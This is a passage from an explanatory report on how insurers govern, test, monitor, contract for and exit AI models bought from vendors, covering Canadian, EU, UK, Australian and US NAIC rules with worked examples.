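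For the same reason, an insurer cannot use closed claims to tell whether the tool beats its existing method. That method appears to have found all 400 frauds, because any it missed are recorded as honest claims. A fairer comparison would be to run both methods on new claims for a few months and investigate a sample of the claims each one flags.

### Canada's guideline on vendor models

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and federally regulated insurers, has set some of the firmest expectations for vendor models. Its *Guideline E-23* applies to insurers from 1 May 2027. The version in force until then covers only deposit-taking institutions, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy model risk management*.

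Under the new text, an insurer gives each externally developed model its own risk rating, because a rating from a parent company may not reflect the risk to a subsidiary. Someone independent of the developers then reviews the model, as often and as deeply as the rating warrants. A change to the model, a significant change in its data or a breach of a performance threshold should also prompt a review. For models with more than negligible risk, the inventory records the version, the approved uses, the known limitations and the date of the next review.

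During consultation, companies asked OSFI to make allowances for vendors, and it mostly declined. They wanted a grace period to validate a vendor's update after it had gone live. OSFI did not add one, although an insurer may have an exceptions policy that allows limited and specific uses before validation is complete. OSFI also made no concession for vendors that refuse to share documents or that rely on proprietary techniques. If a vendor's product contains another company's generative AI model, the review should include that model as an input.

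This is difficult for an insurer whose vendor updates every client on the same night, because the insurer cannot validate a version it has not received. It must obtain advance notice by contract, use the exceptions policy or stop using the tool until it has finished testing. The guideline is therefore likely to favour vendors that let clients stay on an old version for a while. A small insurer may struggle to negotiate that option, and OSFI's promise to apply the guideline in proportion to an institution's size does not increase the insurer's bargaining power.

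### When the vendor keeps the model secret

Vendors have some good reasons for secrecy, since a competitor could copy the model and fraudsters who learned its rules could avoid them. But a vendor can disclose a lot without handing over the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the largest AI developers, distinguishes "black-box" access, where an evaluator sends inputs and studies outputs, from "outside-the-box" access to information such as documentation, logs and training data. A description of the claims used to train the model and a list of its known failures would reveal very little to a competitor.

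If the vendor still refuses, the insurer has four main substitutes, each with its own blind spot.

**Input and output tests** are the most useful. The insurer can send the tool the same claim twice, changing only the postcode, or send it incomplete, extreme and nonsensical claims. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an auditor loses by seeing only outputs. They trained 1,650 small models with differing gaps between two groups' average results, then trained other models, the "auditors", to estimate those gaps. Seeing the inner layers reduced the auditors' average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while sending more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was large enough. An insurer with thousands of claims can therefore test for discrimination fairly well without seeing inside the model.

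The same researchers also simulated a dishonest developer, who answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers detected this no better than chance, however many queries it made. It improved when it saw the raw scores, and again when it saw some of the inner layers. These were toy models with five inputs each, so the exact figures will not apply to a commercial fraud tool. But with any model, outputs alone may not show whether the vendor is demonstrating the one that will score real customers. An insurer can reduce the risk by asking for scores as well as flags, and by later slipping some of its test claims into the live service to see whether the scores match.

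**An external audit** can go deeper, because an auditor bound by confidentiality may see information the vendor withholds from clients. The result still depends on the data the auditor receives. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predicted reoffending and health coverage, and found that anonymising or trimming the individual records could make the measured differences between groups unreliable. An insurer should check which data and which version of the model the auditor used. Even a good audit covers only one version on one date, and it shows how the tool performs on the insurer's own claims only if the test included them.

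**Tighter limits on use** reduce the damage a hidden fault can do. The insurer might let the fraud tool send claims to an investigator but never delay a payment by itself, or restrict it to claims above €3,000. But the insurer learns nothing about the model from these limits, and a tool that wrongly flags 16% of new customers will keep doing so within them.

**Stronger human review** catches faults that show in a single file, but it misses patterns across many files and fraud in claims the tool never flagged. It is also expensive here, because investigators would open between seven and eight files for each fraud they found.

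The substitutes work best together, but three of the four depend on either some cooperation from the vendor or the insurer's own test results. If a vendor of a high-impact system will provide neither scores nor a basic account of its training data, the insurer would do better to buy from another vendor.

### Watching for drift

Once the tool is in use, the insurer needs to know whether it still works, but the true outcomes of insurance claims can take months or years to emerge, as Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. In the meantime, the insurer can compare current claims and scores with those from the original test.

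The most common measure in financial services is the population stability index (PSI). The insurer divides the scores into bands and compares the share of claims in each band then (e) and now (a):

**PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)**

As a rule of thumb, a PSI above 0.2 signals a significant shift. Suppose 70% of claims originally had low scores, 20% medium and 10% high, and the shares are now 55%, 25% and 20%. The PSI is 0.036 + 0.011 + 0.069, or about 0.12. The share of high scores has doubled, and the investigators' workload may have doubled too, but the PSI is still well below 0.2. The insurer should therefore also track the number of flags directly. Solozobov points out that the 0.2 threshold has no theoretical basis and no known error rates.

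Monitoring has a more serious gap when fraud changes but claims look the same. Solozobov added artificial changes to a dataset of about 590,000 transactions. Monitoring the inputs and scores caught every shift in the inputs, but missed the change entirely when only the relationship between inputs and fraud changed. If a gang starts staging accidents that look like ordinary rear-end collisions, comparing claim forms will not reveal the fraud.

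Only outcomes can reveal that kind of drift. As they arrive, the insurer can check whether claims with a fraud score of 30% prove fraudulent about 30% of the time. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes a method that adds up small mismatches between scores and outcomes until the total is large enough to act on. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so an insurer can use it even when the vendor keeps them secret.

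The insurer also needs outcomes for claims with lower scores. In simulations by Revelas and colleagues, always investigating the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud could prevent a model from ever learning the true pattern. Choosing claims at random, with higher odds for higher scores, appeared to avoid the problem. Some honest customers with low scores would then be investigated to improve the statistics, so the insurer should keep the sample small and start with checks that don't involve the customer.

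### Retesting after an update

A frozen test set is a fixed collection of cases with agreed answers, which the insurer runs through each new version of the model. The insurer should keep the cases from the vendor so that they cannot end up in the training data. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set when the model's maker, the version, the prompt or the method for retrieving documents changes, and after major updates to the documents. In systems built on language models, the wording of an answer may differ harmlessly between versions, so the insurer checks for new factual errors, leaks of sensitive information or worse bias.

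A new model can do better on average and still fail on cases the old one got right, so comparing averages is not enough. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small open language models from 2023 to 2025. Average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On one programming test, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. None of the warning signs they tested predicted such failures for every task and update.

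Suppose an insurer's frozen set has 500 medical reports. The old version summarises 450 correctly and the new one 460. The new version fixes 30 summaries that were wrong but introduces errors in 20 that were right. If 14 of those 20 involve handwritten reports, the insurer might accept the update but send handwritten reports to a person. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose doing this systematically, with a separate pass mark for each category of risk and a "gate" that holds back an update if any category falls below its mark.

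An insurer can test an update before using it only if it knows the update is coming. Chishti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, although the version name did not change. Part of the solution is to use a dated version of a language model. As *LLM Code Smells* (2026) explains, a general name such as "gpt-4o" may point to a newer version over time, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" always points to the same one. Many insurers will have to ask their vendor which kind of name its product uses.

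Insurers still need to retest a model even if they use a fixed version. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), model makers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so an insurer that signs a three-year contract should expect at least one forced change. Faults in the maker's servers can also change the model's answers. Chishti and colleagues describe a 2025 incident at Anthropic in which up to 16% of requests to one model were misrouted at the worst point.

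*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Chishti et al., 2026) suggests catching unannounced changes with "canary" cases, a few inputs whose answers reveal a change in the model's typical behaviour. An insurer could run 30 of them every morning. It should run each one several times, because language models can answer the same question differently. In the paper's trial, a piece of code from one model passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suspected a silent change, but the difference could have been ordinary variation, because they ran each prompt only three to five times.

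### AI features that arrive in existing software

An insurer may also start using AI without buying any. Suppose a routine update to its claims software adds a button that summarises medical reports. Handlers use it on 300 files by Friday, but nobody fills in the intake form because no department has proposed a new use of AI.

E-23 appears to cover this. The law firm DWW, in *OSFI new E-23 model risk management guidelines*, counts at least five references in E-23 to models, or services that incorporate models, from outside suppliers. OSFI expects institutions to survey their business periodically for new models, including vendors'. But an annual survey could find the summary button 11 months late. It would be quicker to have someone read every update's release notes and keep new AI features switched off until the insurer has graded them. Requiring vendors by contract to give notice would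 help where their release notes are vague.

A feature that suggests subject lines for internal emails carries almost no risk, and OSFI does not expect full governance for models like that. The summary button needs a proper test, because a handler who trusts the summary may never open the report.

Other features have no button, so staff would have nothing to switch off or report. A document scanner might start to "correct" unlikely dates, or a search tool might start ranking old claims with a model and push the relevant one to the second page. The insurer's best chance of noticing such changes is to run its frozen cases through the whole process, from the scanned form to the final decision.

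## Outsourcing rules, contract terms and exit

An insurer can test a vendor's model on a fixed set of its own cases without permission, but it can inspect the vendor's records or hold back an update only if the contract allows it. The terms the contract must contain depend on what the insurer is buying. In the EU, the insurer must decide separately whether the arrangement is outsourcing under Solvency II and whether it is an information and communication technology (ICT) service under DORA.

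### The two tests

Article 49 of Solvency II applies when a provider performs a function that the insurer would otherwise perform itself. Under the article, reproduced in EIOPA's *Outsourcing*, the insurer stays fully responsible and must notify its supervisor before it outsources a critical or important function. It must not outsource such a function in a way that materially impairs its governance, unduly increases operational risk, hampers supervision or undermines service to policyholders. The detailed rules under the directive, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 274*, also require a written outsourcing policy.

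DORA's test depends on what the provider supplies, regardless of whether the insurer could have done the work itself. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex defines ICT services as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" on an ongoing basis. Renting servers therefore counts as an ICT service, even though few insurers would build a data centre.

The two regimes also define a critical function differently. Under EIOPA's Guideline 60, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Section 11* (2015), a function is critical if the insurer could not serve its policyholders without it. DORA also covers a function whose "defective or failed performance" would materially impair the insurer's compliance with financial services law. That wording suits AI better, because a model can keep running and still deny claims it should approve.

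Guideline 60 may change because EIOPA (2026) proposed in April to shorten its guidelines on several subjects, including systems of governance. *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) reports that the proposal would delete about 83 of 294 guidelines and that the revised set takes effect on 30 January 2027.

### Four arrangements

Suppose an insurer sells motor and travel cover. It licenses a repair-cost model from a vendor and runs it on its own servers. A second vendor's cloud service scores motor claims for fraud. An outside administrator handles the travel claims from first notice to payment and uses its own AI to decide them. The insurer's claims software has a button that summarises medical reports by sending them to another company's language model.

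| Arrangement | Outsourcing under Article 49? | ICT service under DORA? | Critical or important function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair-cost model on the insurer's servers | Usually not | Probably not for a one-time purchase without upkeep; probably yes with continuing updates and support | Yes, if the insurer relies on it to settle claims |
| Cloud fraud score | Probably | Yes | Probably under DORA; arguable under Solvency II |
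| Travel claims administrator | Yes | Not if the handling is a regulated financial service; otherwise unclear | Yes |
| Language model behind the summary button | Usually not, while handlers still read the reports | Yes for the software; the model's maker is a subcontractor | Depends on how far handlers rely on the summaries |

The repair-cost model may fall under neither the outsourcing rules nor DORA. The insurer's own staff run it, so the vendor performs no part of claims handling unless it also retrains and monitors the model for the insurer. *14 regulator comments on DORA RoI* (2026), a summary of regulators' answers by the compliance vendor Copla, notes that a one-time software purchase may fall outside DORA's register of ICT contracts. *DORA European Commission clarifies scope of ICT services* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes such a product as a single, static solution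 without ongoing maintenance. Few AI models fit that description, and one that did would be poorly suited to estimating repair costs because car parts and repair prices keep changing.

A licence with updates is harder to classify. Someone asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) almost exactly this question in April 2024. The EBA rejected it because a broader answer was coming, but that answer did not mention software on a firm's own premises. EIOPA's *DORA187* describes the register's official list of service types as broad enough to cover every ICT service. The list has a category for software licences other than cloud software, which suggests that such licences count as ICT services. Treating them that way is safer, because a mistake would only add a few unnecessary clauses to the contract.

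The cloud fraud score is the clearest ICT service of the four. FESE (2024), a federation of stock exchanges, lists cloud computing, software and data analytics as typical examples. The score is probably outsourcing too, because the insurer's own investigators would otherwise sort the claims. EIOPA (2024) withdrew its guidelines on cloud outsourcing because DORA covers the same subject, but Article 49 still applies. The insurer could pay claims without the score, so it might argue under Guideline 60 that the scoring is not critical. That argument is weaker under DORA, where the test depends on the function the service supports. Claims handling is critical, and a tool that wrongly delays one honest customer in 12 could put the insurer in breach of its duties.

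Hiring a claims administrator is the classic case of outsourcing, but DORA's contract rules may not apply to it. In EIOPA's *DORA030*, the European Commission gives two tests for services from financial firms: whether the service is an ICT service, and whether the provider and its financial services are regulated. If both answers are yes, the service is predominantly financial and does not count as an ICT service. DORA then does not require contract clauses covering the AI that decides the insurer's travel claims, so the insurer has to rely on Solvency II and whatever terms it negotiates. If national law does not regulate claims administrators, the insurer must decide whether claims handling by software is a digital service. It can avoid having to settle whether DORA applies by including the DORA terms in the contract anyway.

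The insurer has no contract with the maker of the language model. DORA requires insurers to keep a register of all their ICT contracts, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets its format. According to the copy hosted by Glama, the register must include subcontractors that "effectively underpin" ICT services supporting critical or important functions. The summary button supports such a function once handlers routinely decide injury claims from the summaries, even if the instructions tell them to read the full report.

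IAIS interprets Insurance Core Principle 8.8 to mean that an insurer should assess whether using or relying on an AI system amounts to outsourcing a critical service, including when the system comes from an "nth party", meaning a supplier's supplier. Tracing these suppliers takes some persistence because a software company may know which language model it uses but not where the model's maker rents its computers. An insurer can reasonably stop where a supplier's failure or mistake would no longer change a decision about a customer.

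### What the contract should contain

DORA's Article 30 requires some terms in every ICT contract and more when the service supports a critical or important function. The NAIC bulletin is much less demanding. It suggests two kinds of term, and only "where appropriate and available".

| Term | DORA | NAIC bulletin | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and audit | Critical functions: unrestricted access, inspection and audit | Audit rights or reports from qualified auditors | The insurer has only the vendor's word that a fault is fixed |
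| Cooperation with supervisors | All contracts | Prompt help with regulators' inquiries | An examination stalls because the vendor will not answer |
| Service levels | All contracts; precise targets for critical functions | No specific term | The vendor calls any performance acceptable |
| Data location and protection | All contracts, with advance notice of a move | No specific term, though examiners may ask to see privacy and security terms | Medical reports move to another country without the insurer's knowledge |
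| Incidents | All contracts: help free or at a price set in advance | No specific term | The parties argue about fees while wrong denials continue |
| Notice of changes | Critical functions: developments that may materially affect the service | No specific term | The insurer finds out from its customers |
| Subcontracting | All contracts state whether the vendor may subcontract critical services, and on what conditions | No specific term | An unknown company ends up running the model |
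| Termination | All contracts | No specific term | The insurer has to keep paying a vendor that breaks the law |
| Exit | Critical functions: a transition period | No specific term | The service ends on the day the contract does |

Lawyers designed most of these terms for ordinary technology, so an insurer has to adapt them for AI. For example, a vendor will usually offer service levels for availability and speed, but the travel insurer's model that misread dates would have met both. The contract for the fraud score should also set targets for results, such as a detection rate of at least 55% and a false alarm rate of at most 8% on a quarterly sample of the insurer's claims. It should state who picks the sample and what the vendor must do if it misses a target.

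The notice clause also depends on those targets, because DORA requires notice of developments that might materially affect the vendor's ability to meet the agreed service levels. If the only target is 99.9% availability, a new version that denies 50 extra claims a week does not trigger the clause. IAIS suggests contract terms on model updates and retraining. These could include 30 days' notice of a new version, early access for testing and the right to stay on the old version until testing ends.

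In the opinion piece *Model Independence Is the AI Strategy Insurers Can't Afford to Ignore*, Haridas (2026) writes that model makers often give little warning when they retire a version. A vendor that builds on another company's model cannot promise insurers more notice than it gets, but it can at least agree to pass on a retirement notice within two working days.

Article 30 covers where data goes and how the vendor protects and returns it, but does not deal directly with what the vendor may learn from the data. The insurer should decide whether the vendor may train models on its claims. If it allows this, its claims data will improve a product that competitors buy. The GDPR limits what a processor may do with personal data, but a vendor may argue that anonymised claims fall outside those limits.

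Article 28(6) requires the insurer to decide in advance how often it will audit the vendor and what it will examine, and to use auditors with the right skills for complex technology. The insurer can ask for the records needed for the tests in the previous section, including version history, logs, test results and a description of the training data. An insurer that negotiates unrestricted access but never inspects the vendor would have done better to use its bargaining power on other contract terms.

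Subcontracting needs particular care because a software company can quickly swap one language model for another. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532, which supplements DORA, entitles the insurer to notice of material changes to subcontracting for critical functions and a chance to object. The contract should define a change of underlying model as material, because the vendor may otherwise treat it as a routine upgrade.

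Under Article 28(7) of DORA, an insurer must be able to terminate a contract even if the vendor has not breached it. This applies if the vendor shows weaknesses in managing ICT risk, such as poor security, if monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the service, or if the arrangement prevents the supervisor from supervising effectively.

Neither DORA's list nor the bulletin specifies who pays for a mistake. The travel insurer already owed the money to the customers it wrongly denied, so its loss was the interest, the letters and the handlers' time. A vendor might accept liability for costs of that size, but it is much less likely to do so for a fine or for lost customers.

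### When the supplier refuses

A large supplier may refuse to discuss these terms with a small insurer. DORA makes the insurer responsible for having them in the contract, so a supplier that refuses a clause may not be breaking any rule. Someone asked the EU's supervisory authorities whether a provider may charge a financial firm "merely for signing" a DORA addendum, and ESMA, the securities authority, lists the question as rejected.

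Many suppliers now publish a standard addendum, such as the *DORA Addendum* from the Dutch company BIT. Because the supplier wrote it, the insurer should compare any such addendum line by line with Article 30 of DORA. Suppliers that already offer full terms to large banks may extend them to any customer who asks for the financial services version.

Article 30 lets the parties agree on alternative assurance if an audit inspection would affect other clients' rights. This might be an independent auditor's report, or a pooled audit in which several insurers share the audit team and the cost. A pooled audit suits small insurers, provided it covers the model they use as well as the data centre. Firms with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets may agree to have an independent third party exercise their audit rights, but few insurers are that small. EIOPA's *DORA 172*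 indicates that insurers outside Solvency II are also outside DORA.

If the supplier will not give notice of updates, the insurer might also use the supplier's model only to suggest which photographs a handler should look at first. It could instead buy through a vendor that accepts the terms and can bear the risk, although the vendor cannot pass on audit rights that the model maker has not given it. DORA's proportionality principle does not give small firms a general exemption from the contract terms. Copla also lists it as a common mistake to believe that EU oversight of a critical technology provider, described in the next section, replaces the insurer's own duties.

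If the missing clause concerns a critical function and nothing can compensate for it, the insurer should not sign. Many insurers will be tempted to sign anyway and record the vendor's refusal as an "accepted risk". In the United States, where the bulletin calls only for terms that are available, that record may be a fair answer to an examiner. In the EU, signing without the clause is a breach, and the record is evidence of it.

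### The United Kingdom and Australia

British rules still distinguish outsourcing from other third-party arrangements, but fewer requirements depend on the distinction. In supervisory statement SS2/21, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects insurers to assess the risk of every third-party arrangement and to apply suitably strong controls to material arrangements, even those that aren't outsourcing. A licensed underwriting model on the insurer's own servers could therefore need nearly the same controls as a cloud service. If a provider of material outsourcing will not accept the terms the insurer needs, the PRA expects the insurer to tell it. This is useful for a small insurer because the PRA may hear the same complaint from 20 others.

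Australia's standard CPS 230 drops the distinction almost entirely. It took effect in July 2025 and has also covered older contracts since July 2026. An insurer must identify its "critical operations", which include claims processing unless it can justify leaving that out. It must also identify its "material service providers", the companies it relies on for those operations or that expose it to material operational risk, and send the regulator, APRA, a register of them every year. It must notify APRA within 20 business days after signing or materially changing a contract for a critical operation, whereas Article 49 requires notice beforehand.

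The Australian approach would save an EU insurer most of the work of sorting the four arrangements. All four could affect claims, so the insurer could start by assessing how much it depends on each. The main advantage of the EU's approach is that Article 30 sets out the contract terms in more detail, which helps the insurer explain to suppliers why it wants them.

### One fault at many insurers

An insurer can manage each of its vendors well and still make the same errors as its competitors. Suppose an underwriting model wrongly refuses 4% of life insurance applicants, and a woman applies to three insurers. If each insurer uses a different model with that error rate, and the models' errors are independent, the chance that all three wrongly refuse her is 0.04³, or about one in 16,000. If all three use the same model and the same data, the chance is one in 25. With real models, the chance is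 in between, because their builders often use similar medical research and data. But if a vendor mistakes a migraine drug for a heart drug, every insurer it supplies would refuse the same applicant.

Shared faults are also harder to notice. Mondaq's *EIOPA 2026 priorities* reports that EIOPA will send national supervisors data on outliers, including insurers that deny an unusually high share of claims. This works when one insurer has a bad model, but if most of the market installs the same faulty update in the same week, denial rates rise together and no insurer stands out. Supervisors would also need to compare each insurer's denial rate with its own past rate. Cloud outages are a more familiar concentration risk and easier to detect, because everybody knows about them within minutes.

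DORA's Article 29 requires insurers to consider concentration before they sign a contract for a critical function. They must check whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether they already have several such contracts with the same or closely connected providers. Both checks concern the insurer's own dependence, so an insurer with a single, easily replaceable fraud vendor could pass them even if 30 competitors use the same vendor. An insurer could also have six software suppliers and not realise that five of them send their text to the same language model.

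IAIS therefore asks supervisors to monitor how many insurers depend on each provider, and suggests surveys as one way to find out. The DORA registers should help in the EU. Their main gap is that insurers need to list subcontractors only for critical functions, so a shared language model may be missing from many registers.

An insurer acting alone can do a little about errors shared across a vendor's clients. It can ask the vendor to tell all clients when one of them reports a serious error. The only drawback for the vendor would be embarrassment. The insurer can also run a second vendor's model on a sample of claims, which would reveal some shared errors, though a small insurer may not be able to afford two licences.

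### An exit plan for a claims model

DORA requires insurers to have, test and review exit plans for ICT services that support critical functions. IAIS adds that a plan should set out the circumstances that would trigger it. For a claims model, these might include the model missing its accuracy targets twice in a row, a competitor buying the vendor, or the vendor giving notice that it will retire the model.

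Suppose the motor insurer receives 2,000 claims a week. Its vendor's model settles 1,200 of them without human involvement, and 18 handlers decide the other 800, spending 40 minutes on each. The insurer needs one plan for leaving the vendor at a time it chooses and another in case the vendor goes bankrupt. The PRA also distinguishes between planned and stressed exits in this way.

| Part of the plan | Planned exit over 12 months | Vendor fails overnight |
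|---|---|---|
| Data | The vendor returns claims, photographs and settings in an agreed format | The insurer uses its own copy |
| Decision logs | The vendor hands over the final logs, and the insurer checks them before it lets the vendor delete anything | The insurer has everything up to the last weekly export |
| Replacement | Four months to choose a model, four to connect and test it | Simple payment rules and handlers |
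| Parallel running | Two months, then two months of gradual transfer | None |
| Staff | Handlers learn the new system before it goes live | Temporary handlers, whom the insurer has lined up in advance |

The insurer should define "data" broadly in the contract. Article 30 guarantees the return of data in an easily accessible format after termination or insolvency, but a vendor may take this to mean only the claims the insurer sent it. The insurer also needs the scores, the reasons recorded for them, the model version used for each claim and the thresholds in use that day. It will probably not get the model itself. A weekly export to the insurer's own storage is safer than relying on a promise to deliver everything at the end, because the administrator of a bankrupt vendor will have more urgent work than answering a former client.

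During parallel running, the old model still decides claims, and the new one scores the same claims without affecting the outcome. Suppose the insurer receives 16,000 claims in eight weeks. If the models disagree on 5%, there are 800 such claims, and handlers can read a random 200 of them in about 133 hours. Suppose they find that the new model is right in 110, the old one in 70 and neither in 20. The new model looks better, but before switching, the insurer should find out what the 70 claims the old model got right have in common. Handlers should also read a random sample of the claims on which the models agree, because both could be wrong.

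The transition clause is needed mainly because parallel running requires the old vendor's cooperation for months after it has lost the customer. DORA calls for an "adequate" transition period but doesn't specify a length. In this example, a 90-day transition would end before the insurer had chosen a replacement. The insurer should also avoid training the new model on the old one's decisions, because the old vendor's licence may forbid it and the new model would copy the old one's errors.

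The overnight plan depends on having enough claims handlers. Each handler has about 30 hours a week for claims and can decide 45 claims in that time, so 18 handlers can decide 810. If the insurer uses a simple rule to pay 700 small claims a week with a garage invoice under €500, another 1,300 still need a person, and the backlog grows by 490 a week. After six weeks, 2,940 customers are waiting. The insurer needs 11 more handlers to keep up. It could get them from an outside claims administrator, but that would be outsourcing a critical function, so it should have the contract ready and have spoken to its supervisor before it needs the help. The €500 rule will also let some fraud through, and the plan should include a figure for how much the insurer will tolerate.

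The insurer could test its exit plan in practice, because a test on paper would miss most of the problems. It could load one weekly export into an empty database, ask someone who did not write the plan to explain 20 denials from the export, and have the handlers work for a day under the €500 rule.

### Where substitution is unrealistic

Haridas recommends "model independence", the ability to switch between models for each task. This is fairly realistic for summaries of medical reports, because several companies sell capable language models and the insurer can rerun its frozen cases on each. He says switching still means retooling connections, retesting outputs and rebuilding workflows that took months to set up. An insurer that keeps its prompts, test cases and logs outside the vendor's product will have less to rebuild.

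A shared fraud database is hard to replace because its value comes from the claims that many insurers have contributed, and a new vendor with better software would start with none of them. The same may be true of a prescription database in life underwriting, or of a specialist model in a small country where only one company has trained on claims in the local language. A cloud provider has competitors, but an insurer that has built its policy, payment and claims systems around one provider's tools could need years to move them.

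DORA still requires the insurer to be able to leave these arrangements without disrupting its business or harming the service to clients. If a fraud database has no rival, the insurer cannot honestly promise equal quality after leaving, but it can plan to work without the database. Investigators would check a random sample of claims and every claim above a certain amount, and the finance department would set aside money for the extra fraud. Before signing, the insurer should also negotiate longer notice, a cap on price increases and a right to keep the results on its own customers, because its bargaining power will be much weaker at renewal.

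## Registration and direct supervision of vendors

A contract can entitle an insurer to see a vendor's test results, but the insurer's supervisor often has no right to see them. US state insurance departments license insurers, so they can demand an insurer's records, fine it or withdraw its licence. Most companies that build models hold no insurance licence. If a vendor holds the validation report for a pricing model, the department has to ask the insurer to get it from the vendor, which may refuse.

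Supervising vendors through insurers also makes it slower to find faults that affect several insurers. Gennady Stolyarov, the Nevada regulator, gave an example in February 2026, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026). A vendor passed on traffic violation records from Nevada and other states, whose laws on commercial violations differ. Insurers used the records without understanding which violations they could charge for under Nevada law. Each insurer was responsible for its own prices, but a department that examined insurers one at a time would have had to find the same mistake repeatedly.

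To address this gap, the NAIC is designing a registry of vendors, while the EU directly oversees a small group of large technology companies.

### From compulsory to voluntary registration

Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft, NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025). It drew 23 comment letters, many of which opposed mandatory registration. In March 2026 the working group's chair, Jason Lapham of Colorado, said commenters had misinterpreted the framework's intent, according to Carlton Fields' *Next Round of Testing* (2026). The group still changed course, and NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) for that month records a consensus on a registry focused on governance, starting with pricing and underwriting. The second draft, NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors*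 (2026), included much of what the objectors wanted.

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of business | All | Property and casualty, such as home and motor |
| Functions | Pricing, underwriting, claims, utilisation review, marketing and fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Registration | Compulsory before insurers may use the model or data | Voluntary |
| Place of registration | State departments or a national database | One registry, which the NAIC would host |
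| Vendor's governance | Regulators approve it before the vendor is fully registered | No approval step |
| Sanction for withholding information | A state may disallow the model | A state may bar insurers from using the model or data |

The narrower scope leaves out most of the systems described earlier. The motor fraud score and the repair-cost model deal with claims, the underwriting score is for life insurance, and nH Predict is for health insurance. The July draft would cover, for example, a vendor that scores roof condition from aerial photographs for home insurers, which use the score to set prices or refuse cover.

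Laura Panesso of ISO/Verisk, a large supplier of insurance data and models, gave practical reasons for narrowing the scope. She said insurers already file their prices and underwriting rules with regulators, so vendor oversight can use the same system, while claims and fraud detection raise other problems, such as keeping investigation methods secret. She estimated that there are hundreds of vendors, and potentially thousands.

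But this means the framework starts with the practices regulators already know most about. Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute said that when consumers complain about how insurers calculated a claim payment, regulators answer that they have no mandate to investigate. Caleb Huntington of Massachusetts noted that the discussion seemed to favour property and casualty insurance over health, and Lapham agreed that regulators were especially concerned about utilisation review. Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *NAIC Report*, describe the July draft as the first phase of a project that should extend to other lines and practices. Until it does, regulators will know least about the vendors whose tools help insurers refuse claims.

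The working group discussed the July draft on 12 August, and NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) for that day records no vote on it. A smaller team was to revise the draft for possible adoption at the autumn meeting, according to Carlton Fields' *Around the Track* (2026). NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* page (2026) lists a one-hour session on 16 November but no decision from it. The team may have changed the July text since August.

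### What a registered vendor would do

Under the July draft, the roof-score vendor would register by disclosing its owners, its responsible officers, how it governs its models and data, and which insurers have bought them. It would also commit to answering regulators' requests within specified times.

The list of customers may be the most useful part. If the vendor discovered that its model had mistaken solar panels for damage, a regulator in Ohio could see at once which local insurers to call. At present the regulator would have to survey the market or wait for the insurers to report the problem.

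The vendor would document each model's purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations, performance and validation. For data, it would document accuracy, completeness, timeliness, origin and how well the data represents the people or property it describes. Regulators could ask for more, including change logs and the results of any bias tests. The vendor should also explain how consumers can see and correct their records. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) objected that vendors generally have no contact with consumers and don't know who an insurer's customers are. Homeowners could therefore send corrections through the insurer, but only the vendor can make changes in its own files, such as replacing an old photograph of a roof.

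Every year, a senior leader with relevant technical expertise would have to attest that the governance programme works and that the model and data comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them for pricing and underwriting. Compliance is hard for a vendor to promise because it depends partly on what the insurer does with the score. One insurer might use the roof score to adjust a premium by 5% while another uses it to refuse cover, and the vendor may not know about either use. In August, some commenters asked for more tailored attestations. A vendor could reasonably attest to what it controls, such as the data it used and the tests it ran.

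The vendor would also have to report material changes to a model or dataset, including its withdrawal. The draft does not define "material" or set a deadline, so a vendor could apparently report a new version after insurers had started using it. The report would go to the registry, which regulators could access, but the draft does not mention access for insurers. An insurer that wants to test a new version before using it would still need a notice clause in its contract.

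### Authority over companies without a licence

The ACLI, the life insurers' trade association, wrote in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (Gyger and Bayerle, 2026) that it knew of no insurance code that would allow a registration regime for vendors. APCIA asked whether the framework was meant to be a model law, a bulletin or something else, and how regulators could enforce it without a statute. This was a strong objection to the December draft, which would have required a company to register with an authority that had never licensed it.

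The July draft mostly avoids the problem. Vendors choose whether to register, and the main sanction uses power that states already have over insurers. If a vendor withholds requested information about a model, a regulator may prohibit insurers from using that model for any property and casualty product in the state. The sanction appears to apply to unregistered vendors too, because the draft places it among the rules on filings, which do not depend on registration. The draft still has a weakness in that it sets no penalty for a false attestation.

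The prohibition would also burden insurers that use the vendor. If 30 home insurers relied on the roof score, all 30 would have to change their prices or underwriting rules because of a refusal they did not cause. APCIA warned that insurers that lose a data supplier might have to abandon long-standing models or retrain them on other data. A regulator would therefore find it much easier to bar a small vendor than one that most of the market uses. An exit plan would reduce the disruption for insurers.

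### Trade secrets and the NAIC's own security

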